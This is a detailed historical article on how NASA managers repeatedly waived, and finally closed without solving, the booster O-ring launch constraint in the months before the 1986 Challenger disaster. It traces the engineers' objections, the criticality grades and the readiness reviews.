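# Repeated waivers of the O-ring launch constraint before the Challenger disaster

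## The booster seals, the launch reviews and what a launch constraint was

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Six months earlier, in July 1985, the NASA office in charge of the boosters had placed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying, on the shuttle after a rubber seal in a different kind of booster joint failed in flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran that office, waived the constraint for six launches in a row. Before the seventh launch, Challenger's, staff entered the problem as closed although nobody had solved it, so the office's register no longer showed a constraint to waive. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, learned of the constraint only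 after its public hearings, when its investigators followed up a reference in one of the motor manufacturer's monthly problem reports.

### The joint and its two rings

The boosters stood on either side of the shuttle's external fuel tank, supplied about 80 percent of the thrust at liftoff and burned out in roughly two minutes. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. The Commission described each motor case as a steel tube about 12 feet across and almost 116 feet long. Thiokol made the tube from 11 sections, joined these into four segments at the factory, filled the segments with propellant and sent them by rail to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked them. The three joints that crews closed at Kennedy on each booster were called field joints. A separate nozzle joint connected the case to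 the nozzle.

A field joint fitted together like a tongue in a groove that ran all the way around the booster. The upper segment ended in a single steel lip, the tang, and the lower one in a two-legged slot, the clevis. Crews lowered the tang into the clevis and fastened the two with 177 steel pins. The pins carried the load, and two O-rings were meant to keep gas in. These were loops of Viton rubber 0.280 inches thick, which sat in grooves on the inner leg of the clevis and pressed against the tang. The ring nearer the burning propellant was the primary, and the one behind it was the secondary. Workers packed zinc chromate putty into the propellant side of the joint to keep heat off the rubber.

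Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Air Force's Titan III booster. The Titan's insulation fit together tightly, and its designers did not intend its single O-ring to bear the main force of the combustion pressure. The shuttle's O-rings had to bear that force with only putty in front of them.

The joint needed pressure from the motor to seal, because squeezing the rings during assembly was not enough. Engineers call this pressure actuation. According to the Commission, gas at ignition was meant to push on the putty, which would move like a piston and compress the air between itself and the primary ring. The air would then force the ring into the gap between tang and clevis, sealing it. If the primary ring failed, the gas that got past it was meant to push the secondary ring into its part of the gap in the same way.

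The rings had to seal very early, because the gap was growing. As pressure rose inside the case, the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bent away from each other, an effect called joint rotation. In the aft field joint, the lowest of the three, investigators calculated that the gap opened by about 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. If the primary ring moved too late, hot gas could already be streaming past it. Rotation also made the secondary ring a doubtful backup after the first fraction of a second of the burn. Marshall's 1980 list of critical parts, which the Commission quoted, included a warning that the secondary ring lost its compression once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, and that nobody knew whether it would seal if the primary ring failed after that point.

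Engineers who took apart recovered boosters found two problems, erosion and blow-by. In erosion, hot gas burns away some of the ring's rubber, often when a narrow jet comes through a hole in the putty and strikes a ring that has already sealed. In blow-by, gas gets past a ring that has not sealed and leaves soot behind it. Blow-by also erodes the ring, and does so faster. Roger Boisjoly, a seal engineer at Thiokol, described it to the Commission as a race between the ring burning away and the ring sealing. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

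After stacking a booster, technicians checked the seals for leaks by pressurizing the space between the two rings through a small port. A NASA review committee pointed out in 1980 that this test pushed the primary ring the wrong way, toward the putty, so that at ignition the ring had to cross its groove before it could seal. The putty could also hold back the test gas and hide a bad primary ring, which Mulloy believed could happen at 100 pounds per square inch. At 200 pounds the gas would break through the putty and expose the leak, but the holes it left gave the motor's hot gas a direct path to the rubber. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (1986) found that engineers had seen such holes many times after flights, and far more often once NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds. The test that gave managers confidence in the primary ring therefore also made the ring more likely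 to burn. Mulloy would later rely heavily on the 200-pound test as a reason to lift the constraint.

### Who had to approve a launch

NASA managed the shuttle in four tiers. Level I was Headquarters in Washington, where Jesse Moore was Associate Administrator for Space Flight at the time of the accident. Level II was the program office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, under Arnold Aldrich, whose job was to see that the whole system worked together. Level III consisted of project offices at the NASA centers. The offices at Marshall were responsible for the boosters, the main engines and the external tank. Mulloy managed the booster project there, and Lawrence Wear managed the motor project within it. Level IV consisted of the contractors, including Thiokol.

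The lines of authority did not strictly follow the numbered levels. Moore told the Commission that the project offices reported to Level II on the shuttle program, while the centers that housed them reported to him on institutional matters. Marshall could therefore report to Headquarters without going through Houston.

According to the Commission, the Flight Readiness Review before each launch began with the contractors, who each certified in writing to Level III that their hardware was ready. At Marshall this stage took several meetings. Thiokol briefed Wear, Wear's group briefed Mulloy, and Mulloy briefed the office above his own. The center's director also heard a presentation. Level III then certified its hardware to Aldrich at Level II. About two weeks before launch, Moore chaired the final review at Level I with the center directors, project managers and senior contractor representatives.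 A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before liftoff. It met the day before launch, at a session called L-1, to close remaining items and review the weather and any new anomalies.

Moore and Aldrich did not inspect booster joints. Through this chain, they learned only what the people below them put on their charts about an O-ring in a nozzle joint.

### Criticality and the register of problems

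NASA graded each component by the worst result its failure could have, on the most adverse assumptions. In the Commission's list of grades, failure of a Criticality 1 component could cause the loss of the vehicle or crew, and failure of a Criticality 2 component could cause the loss of the mission. Criticality 3 covered all other components. An R after the number meant that the component had a backup, so the vehicle or crew (1R) or the mission (2R) could be lost only if the backup also failed. Marshall graded the field joint 1R in November 1980 and changed the grade to 1 in December 1982, when its managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work after joint rotation. The nozzle joint remained 1R.

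Marshall also kept a register of hardware problems, the Problem Assessment System, which Rockwell contractors operated. It covered faults found in flights, in ground tests and in hardware returned to a supplier for refurbishment. Each problem had a numbered record that was supposed to stay open until the problem was resolved. Mulloy and Wear told the Commission that quality staff raised every open problem at the readiness review and checked that the managers had dealt with it, and that someone from the project office initialed the record if a constraint applied. The obvious weakness of this procedure was that quality staff would not raise a problem whose record had been marked closed.

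### The rule of 1980

In a memorandum of 15 September 1980, Robert Lindstrom of Marshall set out when an open problem should stop a launch. The Commission reproduced the memorandum, *Assigning Launch Constraints on Open Problems Submitted to MSFC PAS*, among its exhibits. (The initials stand for Marshall Space Flight Center and its Problem Assessment System.) The guidelines covered only "recurrence control", which means keeping a known fault from coming back. Kennedy tracked repairs to defects on the vehicle awaiting launch in its own system.

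"All open problems coded Criticality 1, 1R, 2, or 2R" automatically counted as launch constraints. A constraint could end in two ways. Engineers could resolve the problem by finding a way to prevent it and establishing which hardware had the fix, or the project could offer "sufficient rationale", such as a different configuration, for concluding that the problem "will not occur on the flight vehicle during pre-launch, launch, or flight".

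That last provision, part of the rule from the beginning, allowed a shuttle to fly with the underlying problem unsolved if there was good reason to think the problem would not occur on that particular vehicle. Read literally, this test is demanding. A booster with a redesigned seal might pass, but a calculation that the seal would probably burn again, though not all the way through, should fail because the problem would still occur. The passage did not limit how many times a project could use the provision or specify who would judge whether a rationale was sufficient. On Marshall's record of the nozzle-joint problem, someone had written by hand that the project manager could lift the constraint.

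Marshall's managers worked with a looser test. Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to present data at the Flight Readiness Review on whether the latest damage lay within the project's "experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. He spoke of making a flight with an "acknowledged chance" that the damage would recur. Managers were already using this reading before the July 1985 constraint. In March 1984 an entry on the record for the field joint stated that some O-ring erosion was possible on future flights. It cited a laboratory test in which a ring with deeper simulated damage had still sealed, and concluded that the problem was not a constraint. Under Lindstrom's wording, tolerable damage that kept recurring was still a reason not to launch, whereas Mulloy's reading meant it could become part of the experience that justified the next flight.

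Project offices across the shuttle program also had to inform Level II of their launch constraints. The Commission found that Marshall did not do so in this case. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or its waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

### Two different waivers

The July 1985 constraint followed the discovery that the primary ring in a nozzle joint of mission 51-B had never sealed, and that gas had passed it and eroded the secondary ring. Mulloy waived the constraint one flight at a time. The order of those flights is hard to follow from their mission numbers, because missions kept their numbers when their dates slipped. The first digit gave the fiscal year of the scheduled launch, the second gave the launch site (1 was Kennedy), and the letter gave the mission's place in that year's schedule. NASA first planned 51-L, Challenger's last mission, for July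 1985, but it flew after three missions whose numbers began with 6. The Commission gave the launch dates as follows.

| Shuttle flight | Mission | Launch date | Constraint on the nozzle-joint record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 51-B | 29 April 1985 | None yet |
| 18 | 51-G | 17 June 1985 | None yet |
| 19 | 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Waived |
| 20 | 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Waived |
| 21 | 51-J | 3 October 1985 | Waived |
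| 22 | 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Waived |
| 23 | 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Waived |
| 24 | 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Waived |
| 25 | 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | None shown; problem entered as closed |

Mission 51-G flew without a constraint because Thiokol did not take apart the damaged 51-B joint until 25 June, eight days after 51-G launched.

These six constraint waivers were separate from an older waiver of the shuttle's "fail-safe" requirement. Since 1977, NASA had required most shuttle subsystems to be at least fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after a failure. A part that did not meet this requirement was classed as Criticality 1 and could fly only under a waiver. The field joint needed one after it was reclassified as Criticality 1 in December 1982, and L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at Headquarters, approved it on 28 March 1983.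 This standing waiver covered the design of the field joint and was approved at Levels I and II. Mulloy issued the constraint waivers at Level III, each for a single launch, in response to a recent failure in the nozzle joint. The nozzle joint did not need a fail-safe waiver because it was classed as 1R, meaning that it was officially considered to have a working backup.

The joint that failed on Challenger was the aft field joint on the right booster, which flew under the fail-safe waiver of 1983. Marshall had opened a separate record for field-joint erosion in February 1984, and that record listed "none" under launch constraints. The nozzle-joint constraint is still relevant to the accident because both kinds of joint depended on paired rings, putty and the same leak check, and Mulloy testified that the readiness reviews considered the two together. It is also unclear whether the constraint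 covered field joints. The Commission found one Marshall document that applied it to all O-ring anomalies, but nobody had entered it on the field-joint record.

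## 1977 to June 1985: a known flaw becomes an accepted risk

Engineers at Marshall had been objecting to the field joint for more than five years when Weeks signed its fail-safe waiver in March 1983. The problem first appeared in a hydroburst test in September 1977. Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor, mainly to see whether the steel would hold. The steel held, but the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bent apart. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would push them together and squeeze the O-rings harder. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural work at Thiokol, told the Rogers Commission that the gap at the primary ring had opened by as much as 0.052 inches.

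### The objections of 1977 to 1979

Thiokol did not think the test had exposed a design flaw. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center that gives the managers' side at length, explains why. The case had gone through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and the rings leaked only in the last few. Thiokol's engineers reasoned that each cycle had pushed the rubber a little farther into the gap until it bunched up and tore. They considered a joint that had survived so many cycles to be sound. They proposed careful assembly and shims, thin metal clips that fit between the tang and the outer leg of the clevis and keep the rings squeezed.

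Leon Ray, an engineer in Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, disagreed. In a study dated 21 October 1977, Ray reviewed the options and rated "no change" as unacceptable because the tang could move outward far enough for the seal to leak. Ray wrote that the best long-term fix was to redesign the tang and tighten the tolerances on the clevis. Shims could improve the squeeze at assembly, but Ray later testified that nobody had data showing they reduced joint rotation.

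Ray then wrote two memos, which branch chief John Q. Miller signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. In the first, dated 9 January 1978, they called adequate shimming mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, dated 19 January 1979, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and gave three reasons. Rotation forced the primary ring out into a widening gap, contrary to accepted practice for O-rings. The secondary ring could lose contact with the tang altogether. Thiokol's contract also required every high-pressure seal in the case to be verifiable, but tests had shown that the secondary seal was unsatisfactory.

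The evidence about the secondary ring came from a 1978 test in which engineers pressurized a case with a gauge in the port between the two rings. Ray told the Commission that as the joint opened, the closed space between the rings grew, so the pressure in it fell below that of the outside air. When the case reached 700 or 800 pounds per square inch, the gauge returned to outside air pressure. Ray took this as proof that the space had vented to the atmosphere, which meant the secondary ring had come completely off its seat.

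In February 1979 Ray also consulted two seal manufacturers, Precision Rubber Products and Parker Seal, about a joint that opened by 0.041 inches. Precision's staff replied that they had never encountered a gap that large. As Ray recalled their letter, Parker's experts wrote that NASA was not supposed to use an O-ring that way but should test as much as it could to satisfy itself that the ring would work.

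The Commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received the memos. Eudy testified that the production line was already running and that a redesign would have taken about two years, but he denied that this had decided the matter. He said that in his engineering judgment the joint was fit to fly, citing seven full-scale test firings in which no O-ring had eroded. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that only one or two of those firings had taken place by January 1978, when two other tests had already shown trouble in the joint.

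The firings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *The Challenger Accident* reports that engineers crawled through the assembled test motors and packed extra putty into any voids, so the test rings were better protected from the gas than the flight rings would be. Marshall's managers still gave the firings more weight than the pressure tests. The shuttle booster was the center's first solid-fuel motor, and they trusted Thiokol's experience over that of their own staff, who specialized in liquid-fuel engines. Ray and his colleagues never asked NASA to ground the motor. They wanted a new joint on hardware built later, and when they did not get it, they pressed for strict assembly rules.

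In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the shuttle's readiness for flight asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including firings with the propellant between 40 and 90°F. NASA answered that the tests already done or under way were enough. The committee had also noted, based on a telephone call, that the secondary ring was there mainly for the leak check and that the design did not require a backup. George Hardy, then the booster project manager, told the Commission that this was "totally foreign" to him, because redundancy had been a design requirement from the start. Marshall graded the joint 1R that November, in the same entry that contained the warning about the secondary ring once pressure reached 40 percent of maximum. When Aldrich read the wording after the accident, he said he would call it Criticality 1.

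### The first burned ring and the change to Criticality 1

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, STS-2, that November, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into the primary ring of the right booster's aft field joint, the same position as the joint that failed on Challenger. That was nearly a fifth of the ring's thickness, and no field-joint ring recovered from a shuttle flight ever showed deeper erosion. Marshall's engineers blamed a hole in the putty, which humidity had made tacky, and expected refrigerated putty to fix the problem. They notified Headquarters but did not enter the damage in the Problem Assessment System, and nobody raised it in the readiness reviews for STS-3. Because Marshall opened no record, the question of a launch constraint never came up.

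Marshall's management accepted Ray's view of the secondary ring in 1982, after high-pressure O-ring tests in May and tests of a new lightweight motor case. On 17 December 1982, it changed the field joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. The new entry described a leak past the primary ring as a single-point failure, meaning it could by itself destroy the vehicle and kill the crew.

That meant the joint violated the 1977 fail-safe rule, which exempted only the main structure, the heat shield and pressure vessels. NASA could either change the joint or waive the rule.

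On 1 December, Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the case for flying on one ring. Most of it concerned the primary ring, since losing the backup mattered less if the primary was dependable. The Titan had flown successfully with a single O-ring per joint, and the shuttle joint had passed its leak checks, pressure tests and firings. In the laboratory, rings had held 1,600 pounds per square inch, 1.6 times the motor's operating pressure, across gaps of an eighth of an inch or more. But the Titan's insulation shielded its ring in a way that the shuttle's putty did not. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the justification also counted five flights without a leak. Those five included STS-2, whose burned ring had held, and STS-4, whose boosters were lost at sea before anyone could examine them.

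McIntosh also argued that the secondary ring would probably stay in place, which contradicted the reason for the new grade. He cited a test of the lightweight case that had shown only 0.030 inches of movement. Commission investigators later asked him what it would have taken to make the joint 1R again, and he replied, "I thought it was already 1R."

### The fail-safe waiver

The paperwork began with a form signed by Maurice Parker, a Thiokol reliability engineer based at Marshall. Several Johnson offices agreed to the change in writing. Glynn Lunney, Aldrich's predecessor as head of Level II, then approved it based on a telephone conversation with Mulloy, without a meeting of the Program Requirements Control Board, which normally considered such changes. Lunney told the Commission that the program sometimes handled a change this way when nobody disagreed with it, and that he considered the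 decision well within the review process. Weeks signed for Headquarters on 28 March 1983, eleven days after Mulloy had presented the criticality change as not an open item at the Level I readiness review for STS-6.

Neither Lunney nor Weeks believed he was approving flight on a single ring. Lunney understood from Mulloy that the joint would have two working seals unless the parts combined at the worst extremes of their permitted dimensions. Keel pointed out that the entry Lunney approved did not mention dimensions, and Lunney agreed. Weeks said he had relied on the 1980 committee's review, which predated the tests that led Marshall to change the grade. When Keel pressed him on whether he had thought the joint redundant, Weeks answered that it was redundant "to a degree".

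Marshall's senior managers shared Lunney's view, so those who granted the waiver thought they were accepting a smaller risk than the one written on the form. Ray and Miller still disputed Thiokol's measurements of how far the joint opened. The two sides eventually agreed to settle the dispute with a "referee" test, but they had not finished it when Challenger flew.

STS-6 lifted off on 4 April 1983, seven days after Weeks signed the waiver. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver in Houston, told investigators that NASA approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection. He may have described his own reasons honestly, but the evidence supports Aldrich and Kohrs, because STS-6 was the first flight after the change of grade and would have broken NASA's own requirement without his signature.

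William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked Lunney what the procedure had accomplished if the program recorded the danger and then changed nothing. Lunney answered that it let people know how critical the joint was and kept a record for those who joined later. The procedure did not reliably do even that, because staff at Marshall and Thiokol kept marking the field joint with its old grade, 1R, in most of their problem reports. The Commission found that grade still in Marshall's register on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

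### How much erosion was acceptable

The field joints were undamaged on the next four flights. Then mission 41-B, launched on 3 February 1984, had erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint. The table lists the damage on each affected flight from STS-2 to 51-D, with measurements from the Commission's appendix on the readiness reviews.

| Mission | Launch date | Field joints | Nozzle joints | What Level I heard at a later readiness review |
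|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 12 November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion | No damage | Nothing at the next review |
| STS-6 | 4 April 1983 | No damage | Heat effect on both primary rings | Nothing at the next review |
| 41-B | 3 February 1984 | 0.040 inches | 0.039 inches | A technical issue; some erosion accepted |
| 41-C | 6 April 1984 | Heat effect on one primary ring | 0.034 inches | Nothing at the next review |
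| 41-D | 30 August 1984 | 0.028 inches | 0.046 inches, with slight blow-by | Erosion was within the "allowable" amount |
| 51-C | 24 January 1985 | 0.038 and 0.010 inches, both with blow-by; heat effect on one secondary ring | Blow-by in both | An acceptable risk |
| 51-D | 12 April 1985 | No damage | 0.068 and 0.011 inches | Nothing |

After 41-B, Marshall finally opened a record for field-joint erosion, number A07934, in which staff wrote that no remedial action was required. But Miller warned on 28 February that if the putty failed, both rings could burn through. The next day Keith Coates, of Marshall's booster engineering office, wrote that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring could seal and that its plans for solving the problem were "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer of United Space Boosters, told Mulloy that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail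 than the Titan's, and recommended a panel to study the putty.

Thiokol answered the question about eroded rings with a calculation. Its engineers believed that a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty could burn a ring only until it filled the small space in front of the ring. On this basis they put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away to imitate erosion had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. They concluded that a ring would still work after the worst erosion the motor could cause. This reasoning was the basis for the 8 March 1984 entry on A07934 that ruled out a constraint.

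The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches was 0.005 inches, or about 5.6 percent of the predicted maximum. Mulloy told the Commission after the accident that the margin had been wide. He compared the worst field-joint erosion in flight, 0.053 inches, with a hot-gas test in which a ring had sealed after losing 0.125 inches, nearly two and a half times as much. Keel replied that the comparison presented at the readiness reviews was different, 0.090 against 0.095, and Mulloy conceded that the margin there was roughly 5 percent. The high pressure in the laboratory test provided some extra allowance, but the 5 percent was still a margin on a kind of damage that the rings' designers had not expected and the original design did not permit.

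Both numbers had weaknesses. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, found that Thiokol's engineers had built their mathematical model of erosion by drawing an average line through earlier data on a somewhat similar material. Individual results were as much as double or as little as half the values on that line. If the 0.090-inch figure had the same scatter, the real maximum could have been 0.180 inches, far more than the laboratory had tested. Mulloy said he had not known this.

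A more basic weakness was that the calculation assumed the primary ring would seal, when the reviews needed to know whether it would. If the ring sealed, the space in front of it filled and the jet died away. If it did not, gas would keep flowing past the ring and burning it, and the 0.090-inch limit would no longer apply. Mulloy accepted this in his testimony, after the damage to 51-B had shown what happened when a ring did not seal, but he maintained that the prediction had been correct for a ring that did.

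Level I accepted the argument in late March 1984 and cleared 41-C to fly with the possibility of some erosion. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, nevertheless ordered a formal review of how crews sealed the joints. NASA classed this order as outside the readiness review, so 41-C could fly before anyone carried it out. Thiokol produced a plan in May but did not give its full answer until August 1985, and the shuttle kept flying in the meantime. In September 1984 Mulloy began calling the erosion "allowable" in his briefings, although the design made no allowance for it.

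### "Within the data base"

The managers also compared new damage with the "data base," which Wear told the Commission meant the program's previous test and flight experience. If the damage from the latest flight resembled damage that earlier flights had survived, the project treated it as familiar and continued. After a flight, the measurements of any eroded ring that had not leaked became part of the data base, and reviewers could use them to support the next launch. Nobody briefed a readiness review on the STS-2 damage in 1982, but when Thiokol presented 41-B in March 1984, the briefings included that damage in the erosion history.

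Feynman asked Mulloy how a damaged seal that had just held showed that the damage would not be slightly worse next time. Chance played a part, since some seals eroded and others did not on the same flight. Mulloy replied that the project had asked the same question and had run tests to find out how much erosion was physically possible. He said the earlier flights only confirmed that actual damage stayed well below that limit.

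This was better than arguing that the shuttle had survived so far, but it made the data base depend on the 0.090-inch calculation, which held only if the primary ring sealed. It also encouraged reviewers to compare flights by depth of erosion, which the calculation predicted. A flight with a new kind of failure could still count as within experience if the erosion was shallow.

### Mission 51-C and the shrinking briefing

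Mission 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at about 53°F, colder than on any earlier launch. The deepest burn was 0.038 inches, less than on STS-2. But gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints and both nozzle joints, and in one field joint it had heated the secondary ring for the first time. Blackened grease covered 110 degrees of that joint's circumference. Boisjoly testified that chemical analysis of the black material found remains of both putty and O-ring. The primary ring had let hot gas through before it sealed, which cast doubt on the assumption behind the 0.090-inch limit.

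Mulloy recognized that something had changed, and on 31 January he sent Wear an urgent message asking for a history of every case of erosion or blow-by for the readiness review of the next planned mission, 51-E. He also wanted to know what would limit the flow of gas past a primary ring.

Thiokol presented its most detailed analysis so far to Mulloy on 8 February. Its engineers explained that cold stiffened the putty and made the rings smaller and harder, and for the first time they told a readiness review that low temperature had increased the chance of blow-by. They then gave reasons to fly anyway. The weather before 51-C had brought the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so they did not expect it to recur soon, and they said the erosion was consistent with earlier experience. Because the secondary ring had survived, they took the damage as evidence that the joint had a working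 backup, although Marshall had officially decided two years earlier that it could not count on one. They acknowledged that the next flight could behave the same way and called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable".

The briefing became shorter at each level it reached:

| Date in 1985 | Review | What the reviewers received |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Booster project, chaired by Mulloy | Thiokol's full analysis, including the effect of cold |
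| 12 February | Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office | An 18-page version, which still linked cold to blow-by |
| 14 February | Marshall's center director | A brief mention, without detailed analysis |
| 21 February | Level I at Headquarters | One chart on the problem, with no mention of temperature |

The Level I chart for 51-C listed hot gas past the primary rings of two field joints, named mission safety as the concern, and described the risk as acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy". (The Commission's main report counts one chart at Level I, while its appendix counts two.) It cited the 41-C review of the previous March, but that review had dealt with rings that eroded after sealing, whereas on 51-C gas had got past the primary rings. The claim of redundancy also contradicted the joint's official criticality rating and the waiver that Headquarters had signed.

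Weeks told the Commission that the readiness reviews had never hidden the erosion. The Level I briefings on 41-B, 41-D and 51-C partly support him, since headquarters did know that rings were burning. But headquarters did not learn from the review that Thiokol thought cold made the problem worse, and Weeks said he did not think he had known this. Keel described how much the analysis had been diluted as it was passed up to headquarters, and Weeks agreed.

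*The Challenger Accident* offers a more sympathetic explanation. Each higher review had to cover more projects in limited time, so every presentation got shorter, and Mulloy and Thiokol honestly believed that the joint was safe. Limited time could explain why there was only a single chart, but a line about the cold would have fit on it. Boisjoly recalled that Mulloy had objected to some of Thiokol's original statements about temperature. Mulloy told the Commission that he could see no correlation between temperature and damage, because rings had also been damaged on warm days.

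Houston was unlikely to learn the details any other way. In 1983 Level II stopped requiring Marshall and the other project offices to report flight safety problems and trends, except those involving shared hardware or connections between major parts. The Commission checked Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 and found that none had gone to Level II's managers.

Thiokol followed up on the effect of cold with a bench test, reported on 3 June 1985. Its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint to see whether the rubber would stay in contact with them. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. A secondary ring had only a fraction of a second after ignition to take over. Thiokol described these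 results to Marshall in a letter of 9 August.

NASA cancelled mission 51-E because of problems with its payload. The next launch was 51-D, in April, and its readiness reviews did not discuss the damage on 51-C again. One of 51-D's nozzle rings lost 0.068 inches, just under the 0.070 inches that Thiokol had said in February was the most a primary nozzle ring should lose. The Commission found no mention of the 51-D damage in any readiness review. NASA used the hardware prepared for 51-E on mission 51-B. On 25 June, Thiokol took apart 51-B's left nozzle joint and found that the primary ring had never sealed.

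## July 1985 to January 1986: the launch constraint and its six waivers

The primary ring in 51-B's left nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches of its 0.280-inch thickness, and the damage ran all the way around. The secondary ring had held, but hot gas had burned away 0.032 inches of it. On 12 February, reviewers at Marshall had heard that a primary nozzle ring should lose at most 0.070 inches and a secondary 0.004. The losses were nearly two and a half times and eight times the predicted maximums, respectively. The Rogers Commission later calculated that if erosion in a field joint exceeded its prediction by the same ratio, the primary ring would lose 0.225 inches, with no dependable ring behind it.

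The damage was also of a different kind. Mulloy told the Commission that every earlier primary ring had sealed, even if it had burned a little. This one never sealed, so gas kept flowing past it until the space between the two rings had also filled.

The joint was at about 75°F at launch, so cold could not explain the failure, and suspicion fell on the leak check. Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, testified that 51-B was the last flight whose nozzle joints were checked at only 100 pounds per square inch. At that pressure the putty could hide a leak, so technicians might have passed a ring that was never able to seal. McDonald also mentioned the possibility that a ring could pass the check on one side of its groove and then fail to seal after crossing to the other. The check pushed the primary ring against the wrong side of the groove, which was wider in the nozzle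 joint than in the field joint. Raising the pressure to 200 pounds would expose a ring that leaked during the check, but not one that failed only after crossing the groove.

### What Headquarters heard on 2 July

An engineer from NASA Headquarters was in Utah when Thiokol opened the joint. Three days later, on 28 June, a memorandum to Weeks at Headquarters identified the 100-pound check as the cause. It also reminded him that Headquarters had ordered a review of the seals more than a year earlier and that Thiokol still had not responded.

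On 2 July, Level I held its readiness review for the next flight, 51-F. The booster project presented the 51-B failure, attributed it to the leak check and proposed the 200-pound check as the fix. Moore recalled hearing about the burned primary ring and "some 10 or 12 percent erosion" on the secondary. He also recalled being told that the higher pressure would minimize or eliminate the erosion, and that the project considered the matter closed. According to the Commission, nobody mentioned that the primary ring had lost far more than the predicted 0.070 inches.

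Moore also did not hear that technicians were already using the fix, a leak check at 200 pounds. They had checked both nozzle joints of 51-D and both of 51-G at that pressure, and the Commission found erosion in all four. The presenters may not have known about the rings from 51-G, which had launched 15 days before the review. But 51-D had flown in April, and one of its nozzle rings had eroded by 0.068 inches.

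### A constraint on one joint

Marshall recorded the constraint on 10 July 1985, eight days after the Level I review at which Headquarters managers accepted the reasons for flying 51-F. The managers therefore could not have discussed the constraint at the review. Marshall numbered the problem A09288 and titled it "O-Ring Erosion in the Case to Nozzle Joint".

Mulloy testified that he decided to impose the constraint. He called the burned secondary ring a "very new and significant event that we certainly did not understand". Under the 1980 rule, he had little to decide, because any open problem with a 1R part was already a constraint. The rule also covered the field-joint erosion that Marshall had been tracking since February 1984, but the record of that problem still listed no constraint.

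Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not constrained the field joint at the same time. He said he had not really thought about it before. His best explanation was that his office had been watching primary rings erode in both kinds of joint, whereas erosion of a secondary ring was new. Ride replied that the project relied on the same kind of analysis for both joints, so if 51-B had shown the analysis to be wrong for the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joint.

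Mulloy answered that the 100-pound leak check was at fault, and that field joints were already getting the 200-pound check. But the field joints of 51-C had passed the 200-pound check, and in January 1985 gas still blew past two of their primary rings and heated a secondary, so a weak leak check was not the only way for a primary ring to fail. The launch constraint applied only to the nozzle joint, although the field joint was more dangerous. McDonald told the Commission that Thiokol's engineers thought they would be in bad trouble if the 51-B failure ever happened in a field joint, because "the nozzle has a much better secondary seal".

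### The six waivers

Staff wrote in the entry for 51-F that the problem was not a constraint to that flight and gave their reasons. A 100-pound leak check confirmed that the secondary ring was seated. In small hot-gas tests, nozzle rings had survived the loss of 0.125 inches. A mathematical model predicted that a secondary ring would erode by at most 0.075 inches, and the secondary ring on 51-B had lost only 0.032 inches.

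Randy Kehrli, a Commission investigator, reported that separate entries lifted the constraint for 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. The project office had to initial the record each time to show that the readiness review had dealt with the problem. Either Wear or Jim Thomas, who headed the engineering branch in Wear's office, initialed it. Wear thought that most of the initials had an L for "lifted" beside them.

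Mulloy had the authority to impose and lift the constraint, and he agreed when Rogers said to him, "you put it on and you take it off". He said he consulted Wear, who brought him the reasons for flying. Quality staff told his review board when a constraint was open and checked that the managers had discussed it. Mulloy was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch, so he was judging his own project's reasons for flying.

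Mulloy's testimony is stronger evidence of this arrangement than the handwritten note that the project manager could lift the constraint. The note was on a printout dated 26 February 1986, four weeks after the accident. Kehrli said only that it was there when the Commission received the document, so it does not show that anyone had written the rule down in 1985.

A constraint could still stop a launch. Arthur Walker, a member of the Commission, asked Wear whether he had ever refused to waive one, and Wear said no. Mulloy then described a case from 1983, when the nozzle itself, rather than its O-rings, had burned too deeply on STS-8. Some people wanted to fly STS-9 with the nozzles it already had, but Mulloy refused. NASA rolled the shuttle back from the pad and replaced a booster segment, which delayed the launch by about two months. Mulloy approved the flight after engineers had found the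 probable cause and established that it was absent from the new nozzle.

That decision met the standard of the 1980 rule, since engineers had good reason to think that the problem would not occur on STS-9. The 51-F entry instead argued mainly that the secondary ring would survive if the primary failed again. Mulloy made the argument that the rule required in his testimony, when he said he had not expected a repeat because of the 200-pound check. He did not invent this argument after the accident, since the project had presented the higher pressure as the cure on 2 July, but it is missing from the 51-F entry.

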